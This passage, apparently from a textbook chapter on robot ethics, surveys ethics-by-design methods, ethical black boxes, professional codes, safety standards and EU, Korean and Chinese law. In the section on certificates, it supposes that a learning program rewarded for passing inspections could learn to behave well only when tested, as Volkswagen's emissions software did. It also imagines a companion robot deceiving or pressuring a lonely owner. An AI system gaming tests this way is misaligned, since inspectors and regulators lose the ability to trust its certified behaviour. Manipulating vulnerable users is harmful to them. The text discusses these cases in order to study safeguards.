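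That seems right for problems that occur in nearly every project, such as biased data. But the Viennese students would not have found "helpfulness" this way, and the team would have to rely on its ethicist to think of the daughter's phone calls. A company could use the 63 tasks as a check after talking to the people affected.

The procedure requires that an AI system never make the final decision on an important personal, moral or political matter. A company that followed this requirement would have little use for ethics by design in Dignum's original sense, in which the machine itself reasons about what is right.

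### Requirements for self-driving cars

Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues drew up a table of ethical requirements for self-driving cars from the research literature and existing guidelines, and discussed it with experts and at public lectures. They later adapted it to robots in general. Privacy, for example, differs between the two, because a home robot's owner can mark rooms as private, while a self-driving car films thousands of people who have no say. The adapted table has 21 rows, ten on technical challenges and eleven on social ones, and each row gives a requirement, the difficulties and some ways to address them.

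The row on reliability, for example, covers what happens when a network is unavailable, and recommends moving from *fail-safe* to *fail-operational* designs. A fail-safe machine goes into a safe state, usually by stopping, when something breaks. That works for a robot vacuum cleaner, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. A fail-operational car can keep driving well enough to reach a safer place. An engineer could turn this into a test, such as requiring a car that loses its connection at 100 kilometres an hour to stay in its lane and reach the hard shoulder within a minute.

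Other rows are much harder to turn into a test. Under "dignity and solidarity", the only guidance is that the requirement should apply to the whole system of people and technology, so an engineer could not tell whether a car had met it. The row on freedom is more useful because its recommendation is to determine how much control people have and tell them. This would rule out the button that a driver could never press in time.

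When Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues adapted the table, they found that cars raise almost all the issues that other robots do, but they had to add a row on the psychological effects of social robots, including deception and emotional attachment. Anyone who relied on the car list for a companion robot would have missed the issues that matter most for it.

A more specialised list now exists for social robots. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed the research literature, asked two groups of technology ethicists to check the resulting values, and put the values into a web tool called the HRI Value Compass, which they tried in a pilot study. The tool is meant for researchers designing a robot, who could use it to spot a value that nobody mentioned in the interviews.

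### The ethical black box and mock accidents

Testing before sale will not find every fault, so designers must also plan for accidents. In 2017 Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an *ethical black box*, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The box continuously records what the sensors detected, what the robot decided and what its motors did, with a timestamp for each entry. Winfield, Jirotka and others published a draft standard for ethical black boxes in social robots in 2022.

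The researchers illustrate the recorder's use with an imaginary accident. A neighbour finds an elderly woman on the floor of her home while her care robot wanders aimlessly. She has bruises on her legs, and the robot did not raise the alarm. Without a recorder, investigators could only guess whether the robot knocked her over or bumped into her after she had fallen. The recorder's data would let them compare the time of the collision with the time she stopped moving, and check whether the robot detected the fall.

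Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If a robot recorded 100 four-byte numbers ten times a second, it would produce about 350 megabytes a day, so a month of data would fit on a cheap memory card. Video would take far more space and defeat the purpose of the shutter. The home robot's recorder should store the shutter's position and the distances to obstacles, but no pictures from private rooms.

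A record does not always contain an explanation. If a neural network made the decision, the box can store only the network's inputs and outputs, and investigators would have to run the network again to find out what led to the decision.

Investigators also need to talk to people. Winfield and colleagues say that technical standards for ethical machines must come with processes for accident investigation. To develop such processes, Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, designed mock accidents with real robots, in which volunteers play the victim, the witnesses and the investigators. The organisers know what happened, so they can test the recorder by checking whether the investigators find out. But a staged accident reveals little about whether a manufacturer would hand over a record that showed it was at fault.

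### Whether these methods change products

Most of the evidence comes from people who developed the methods. Spiekermann and Winkler report three case studies in which participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students of innovation management found 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler say their approach detects ten times as many harms as ordinary development.

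People who spend hours looking for harms plausibly find more of them, but the number also depends on how finely they divide them. "The company sells recordings" and "the company sells transcripts" could be one harm or two. A list of 54 may also contain many that hardly matter. The students' lists were ideas on paper, so they don't show that patients got a better service.

In one telemedicine case study, the managers had already settled the purpose of the business and were reluctant to change it in response to the ethical analysis. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that companies should begin the analysis as early as possible. Another conclusion is that the method can identify a problem without ensuring that anyone fixes it.

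The most favourable evidence is an interview with the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform. He said the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and that he would definitely use it again. This is one man's estimate, given to Spiekermann, who helped to create the method. It also concerns the design process, which may change a great deal without much effect on users.

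There was even less evidence for Brey and Dainow's procedure when it was new. Jansen and colleagues admitted in 2021 that people had little practice with ethics by design in actual use cases, and they listed resistance among developers as one of the difficulties. Two training courses that October attracted 140 registrations, and 70 people attended. These figures show some interest, but not whether anyone changed a product as a result.

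A better, though expensive, test would give the same brief to two similar teams. One would use IEEE 7000, and the other would spend the same extra time on an ordinary design review, so that the effect of the method could be separated from the effect of additional weeks of thought. People would then live with both robots without knowing which team had built which.

### Doubts about feasibility and box-ticking

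In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) question whether anyone can, or should, build machines that reason ethically. They point out that letting an artefact make ethical decisions is itself an ethical decision. Alternatives include a human supervisor or a road that controls the cars on it, and they expect machines to need explicit ethical reasoning only in special circumstances. The shutter supports this view, since it protects the owner's privacy without reasoning.

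They also say that society should demand proof of a machine's ethical abilities before trusting it, because people assume that other people are moral agents but cannot assume this about machines. Yet nobody has clearly described what that proof would be. This is a serious problem for a robot that weighs one person's needs against another's, but much less serious for a requirement like the one about private rooms, where an inspector can measure whether the camera has power.

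Dignum and colleagues also note that most research assumes a fixed set of norms, although norms change, partly because of technology. This concern applies fully to ethics in design, since the owner of the home robot may insist on a private bedroom at 75 and want the robot to watch over her there at 85. Dignum and colleagues therefore call for methods that support changes in norms and keep those changes traceable. Under IEEE 7000, a company can reopen the analysis when a value does not materialise as planned or an unexpected one appears, but this works only if someone still visits the owner after the sale to ask about such changes.

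Gonzalo Génova, one of the authors, has a deeper worry that engineers treat ethics as following a code of conduct, whether they program the code or let a machine learn it from examples. He thinks this leaves out the more basic ability to recognise a human being as someone worthy of respect. The home robot lacks that ability. The design process can partly make up for this because the people who decided on the shutter had the ability, but they could use it only for the situations they thought of.

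A more practical criticism is that the process can become box-ticking. A company could hold the interviews, fill in the register and then sell the robot it had already planned. The standard leaves room for this because managers take part in the ranking and may prefer the values that cost least. IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021) describes conforming projects as balancing time and budget limits with long-term values, and a company can easily do this in its own favour.

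In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a checklist for fairness in AI together with 48 people who worked on AI systems. They found that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who were already raising concerns, but that its effect also depended on the organisation's culture. An engineer who worries about the camera can point to an unfinished item on the list, but this helps little if her manager rewards only speed.

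Defenders of the longer procedures reply that nobody can deal with ethical problems by reading a single page. They suggest that even half a per cent of the time spent on a project could amount to weeks or months. On a project of ten person-years, half a per cent is about eleven working days. That is enough for some interviews and a risk assessment, but probably not for 63 tasks or the whole of IEEE 7000. A company that allowed only that much time would be under pressure to complete the steps as a formality.

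Precise requirements make empty compliance easier to detect. Testers can check whether a robot meets the requirement about private rooms, but they can't check a promise as vague as "We respect your privacy". If a company published the requirement with its test results, a consumer organisation could buy a robot and repeat the tests.

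## Ethics for design: codes, standards and law that bind engineers

IEEE 7000 is voluntary, so a company can skip the interviews and sell its home robot without a shutter. Codes, standards and laws differ in how firmly they bind companies and engineers. Professional codes are the weakest, since the worst penalty for breaking one is losing a membership. Liability law is the strongest, and under it a manufacturer may have to pay an injured person even if it was not careless.

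### Codes of ethics and an experiment with developers

IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, publish codes of ethics for their members. IEEE's code puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first. The ACM's 2018 code calls for extraordinary care with machine learning. Under the code, developers who cannot reliably predict a system's future risks should reassess them often as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. Taken literally, this rule is demanding for a robot that learns, because the manufacturer would have to keep checking machines in thousands of homes.

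Neither society asks its members to prove that they follow the code. It can discipline or expel a member, but only after someone complains. In most countries a software developer needs no licence, so an expelled member could keep working on the same robot. Vagueness is another weakness. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint code of ACM and IEEE's Computer Society, warns that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty", so it has a full version with examples.

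McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the ACM code affects what developers decide. They asked 63 students and 105 professionals to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half learned only that the company had strong ethical standards, while the rest saw the code. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, many based on real questions from an online programming forum. The code made no statistically significant difference to any decision in either group.

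One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept a car's emissions within the legal limit only when it detected an official inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. With groups of this size, it could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only whether the text of the code added anything to a general appeal. It measured what people said they would do, and they had nothing to lose by ignoring the code. Of eight earlier studies in other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found fewer unethical decisions when there was a code and two found no effect.

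Enforcement probably matters more than wording. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices at work, after allowing for other influences, but that enforcing one did.

News stories may help too. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the story changed anyone's mind, but teaching engineers about real accidents would be an easy way to find out whether it can.

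Later research suggests that many engineers can already identify their concerns but lack the power to act on them. In 2023 David Gray Widder and colleagues reported on a survey of 115 software developers and interviews with 21. Some felt unable to pursue their concerns because they could not risk their jobs or because their employers rewarded other things. Volkswagen's engineers had raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. Engineers can cite a code when they object, but it does not protect them if they lose their jobs for doing so.

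### Safety standards and what a certificate covers

Standards have more force than codes when a customer or a regulator asks for a certificate. ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main international standard for robots that help people in daily life. The manufacturer assesses the robot's physical hazards, reduces them and documents the result, and can pay a testing body to check the work. Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed that partly detaches to become a wheelchair, was among the first products certified, also in 2014. If a product stops meeting the standard, the testing body can withdraw the certificate, but any further penalty depends on a contract or a law.

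In June 2026 the second edition was still a final draft awaiting approval at ISO. It extends to service robots in businesses as well as homes and covers the conditions for physical contact between robots and people, but it excludes industrial and medical robots. The European version, CEN's *Robotics* (2024), has no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people, so a delivery robot that crosses a street needs further rules.

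Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. Its latest revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The standard now includes requirements for robots that work alongside people. In April 2026 ISO had a working draft of standard 25874, which covers safety requirements common to both kinds of robot. The draft distinguishes industrial workplaces, which the public cannot freely enter, from places where people of any age or ability may meet a robot.

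If a safety system cuts the power to a two-legged humanoid's motors, the robot falls over, possibly onto the person the system was supposed to protect. None of these standards was written to solve this problem. In 2025 an ISO group began drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, but it will not cover humanoids in homes.

These standards also cover only physical safety. A companion robot could be certified not to pinch fingers and still deceive a lonely woman by telling her it missed her. A cart could stop safely for every patient but always make the ones on crutches wait. BS 8611 covers such harms, but only as guidance.

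A certificate also covers only the machine as the laboratory tested it, and a learning robot may behave differently a year later. Software can also comply only during the test, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. A learning program rewarded for passing inspections might develop the same behavior without anyone having planned it.

### The Machinery Regulation and robots that change

European law deals with this problem directly. Several laws that affect robots start to apply within two years of one another:

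| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in certain products, and equivalent requirements for machinery |

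The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, including any hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. Several requirements are particularly relevant to a robot that keeps learning:

| Requirement | What it could mean for the hospital cart |
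|---|---|
| The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space | It may learn quicker routes, but not one through an operating theatre |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous | Hurried staff cannot teach it to speed past patients |
| It must be possible to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must last a year | A record shows why it did not brake |
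| It must be possible to correct the machine at all times | A technician can remove a bad habit |
| Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators what it will do and why | It announces that it is backing into a doorway to let a stretcher pass |

The record is less useful than the ethical black box that Winfield and Jirotka proposed. Under the regulation, the record's only purpose is to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. An injured patient has no right under the regulation to see it.

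To show that a machine conforms, the manufacturer compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must keep the documents for at least ten years and show authorities the source code if they need it for their checks. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that need an independent assessor, two of which are safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The assessor examines only the safety system, so it would check a learning program that detects people in front of the cart, but not one that decides which of them may go first.

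It is unclear how many robots fall into these two categories because, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, the regulation does not technically define self-evolving behaviour. The term may cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common ones that learn in the laboratory and then stay fixed. The narrow reading would give manufacturers a reason to freeze their robots' software, which makes behaviour easier to test. But a frozen neural network is no easier to understand than one that is still learning, so the wider reading would protect people better.

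Manufacturers can usually simplify their task by following a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has officially listed. Authorities then presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reports that no such standards existed for AI in machinery by August 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until they appear, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

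A manufacturer that discovers a breach must correct, withdraw or recall the machine, and inform the authorities if the machine poses a risk. If the manufacturer fails to act, the authorities can have the machine recalled. They can also demand action on a machine that meets every requirement but still endangers people. Each member state sets its own penalties, which may be criminal for serious breaches, and must notify the Commission of them by 20 October 2026.

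Some of these duties can pass to the customer. Under the European Union's rules, anyone who substantially modifies a machine in the course of their work takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that mounted a robotic arm on its cart could take them on if the arm created a new hazard that required extra protective devices. Editing the cart's rule about stretchers probably would not count as a substantial modification. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt.

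The regulation also has gaps where learning robots may be hardest to supervise. It excludes household appliances covered by the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment, and these probably include most robot vacuum cleaners. It is less clear whether a humanoid sold for housework counts as a household appliance. If it does, its maker will have to meet the general safety rules for such products but not the regulation's specific requirements about learning.

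### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in a machine that needs independent assessment, so the maker of a cart with a learning collision detector would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties and removed most of this overlap. Almost none of those duties will now apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The amendment, as reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, refers to AI Act provisions such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale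 and reporting serious incidents.

One set of rules is easier to follow than two, and EUROGIP notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations, not abolish them. But some protections could be lost. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, whereas the Commission's instruction is to add "health and safety requirements". A cart that gave way less often to some ethnic groups might injure nobody, so those requirements might not cover it. The Commission's list also omits the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, such as having trained people oversee them. A hospital would no longer have those duties, though it would still have others under laws such as those on safety at work.

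For about 18 months from January 2027, manufacturers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for learning machines, but not yet the AI Act's additional ones.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union explains that systems intended only for convenience or efficiency do not perform a safety function. Even if a cart's route planner is intended only for efficiency, it would still count as a safety component if a planning error could send the 200-kilogram cart down a staircase, because that failure would endanger people or property.

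Some of the AI Act's duties do not depend on this classification. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A companion robot that pressured a confused owner into buying upgrades might break this ban, which carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These duties are closer to ethics than a force limit is. However, "significant harm" would be hard to prove if the robot only made its owner feel guilty about going out.

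### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

The laws on machinery and AI require manufacturers to satisfy an authority, while the Product Liability Directive requires them to compensate people injured by their defective products. The EU adopted a new version of the directive in 2024 to replace the one from 1985. As before, victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

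Suppose the hospital cart learns to cut corners and breaks a patient's hip. Several of the directive's changes would help her. The directive treats software as a product, and a court judging whether the cart was defective must consider the effect of the cart's ability to keep learning. The recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after sale if they come from software, updates or missing safety updates under its control.

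Andreas Matthias described this case as a responsibility gap. The directive largely closes the gap for compensation, without establishing whether anyone deserves blame.

The patient's case also becomes easier to prove. If it is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the cart did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A breach of the Machinery Regulation could therefore lead to both a penalty and damages. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect is likely.

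Manufacturers can still escape liability in most cases by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for neural networks, because experts often disagree about what testing could have revealed.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover humiliation, deception or unfair treatment that causes none of these harms. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some claims for other harms, such as discrimination, easier to bring, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

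### South Korea and China

South Korea has chosen narrower rules with definite tests. Until 2023 its traffic law treated delivery robots as vehicles, so they could not use pavements. They now count as pedestrians, and may use pavements, only if they pass a safety certification, which is open to robots weighing up to 500 kilograms with a top speed of up to 15 kilometres an hour. The company operating the robot must have insurance, and whoever operates it can be fined for breaking traffic rules. These rules are easy to enforce because a police officer can check a certificate much more easily than an algorithm.

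The country was less successful with ethics in general. In 2007 its government announced a charter of robot ethics for makers, users and robots, but the drafts never became binding rules.

Five industry organisations in Shanghai, China, published guidelines for humanoid robots in July 2024. Under the guidelines, makers should ensure that their robots protect human dignity and do not threaten people's safety. Makers should also set up risk warnings and emergency procedures, and train users to behave ethically and lawfully. The guidelines cover more ethical issues than South Korea's certificate does, but they are voluntary, and a maker can claim that its robot respects dignity without having to prove it.

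### Whether duties on people are enough

The British principles of robotics place all the responsibility on people, so someone who accepts them might conclude that a robot needs no ethical rules of its own. If a manufacturer must prove that its machine is safe and pay for any harm, it has a strong incentive to find the best protection, whether that is a bumper, a fence or software. European law mostly follows this approach. None of the laws described here requires a robot to reason about ethics, and most let engineers choose the method.

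That argument is a good one for physical safety, where harms are serious enough for victims to sue and authorities to act. But even here the law depends on limits inside the machine. A manufacturer that signs a declaration for a learning cart still has to keep the cart within its permitted space. Unless it builds walls, it has to give the cart a boundary that learning cannot change, and that boundary is a machine-readable rule, even if it isn't called an ethical one.

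Ethical robots depend at least as much on the duties that bind their makers as on the rules programmed into them. A manufacturer that finds a rule expensive can delete it, and changing one sign was enough to turn Vanderelst and Winfield's helpful robot into an aggressive one. Winfield and colleagues therefore argue that ethical machines need governance, so that people can check how they decide and have grounds for trusting them. The Volkswagen emissions case shows the harm that can result when the people who write the rules have bad aims. McNamara and colleagues cite estimates that the emissions led to 59 early deaths in the United States, and that the company had paid $30 billion by 2017, a punishment that came too late to prevent those deaths.

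Duties on people are least effective against small, frequent wrongs. A patient on crutches who waits two minutes for the cart every morning has no injury to claim for, and no authority will recall a cart for making her wait. A rule inside the cart would help her, and the hospital can require one in the purchase contract. The contract could require the cart to give way to stretchers, wheelchairs and people on crutches, with a week of trials on a busy ward before the hospital pays. The manufacturer would then have a legal duty to supply an ethical rule that is not in any statute. A warehouse where carts never meet the public could leave that clause out.
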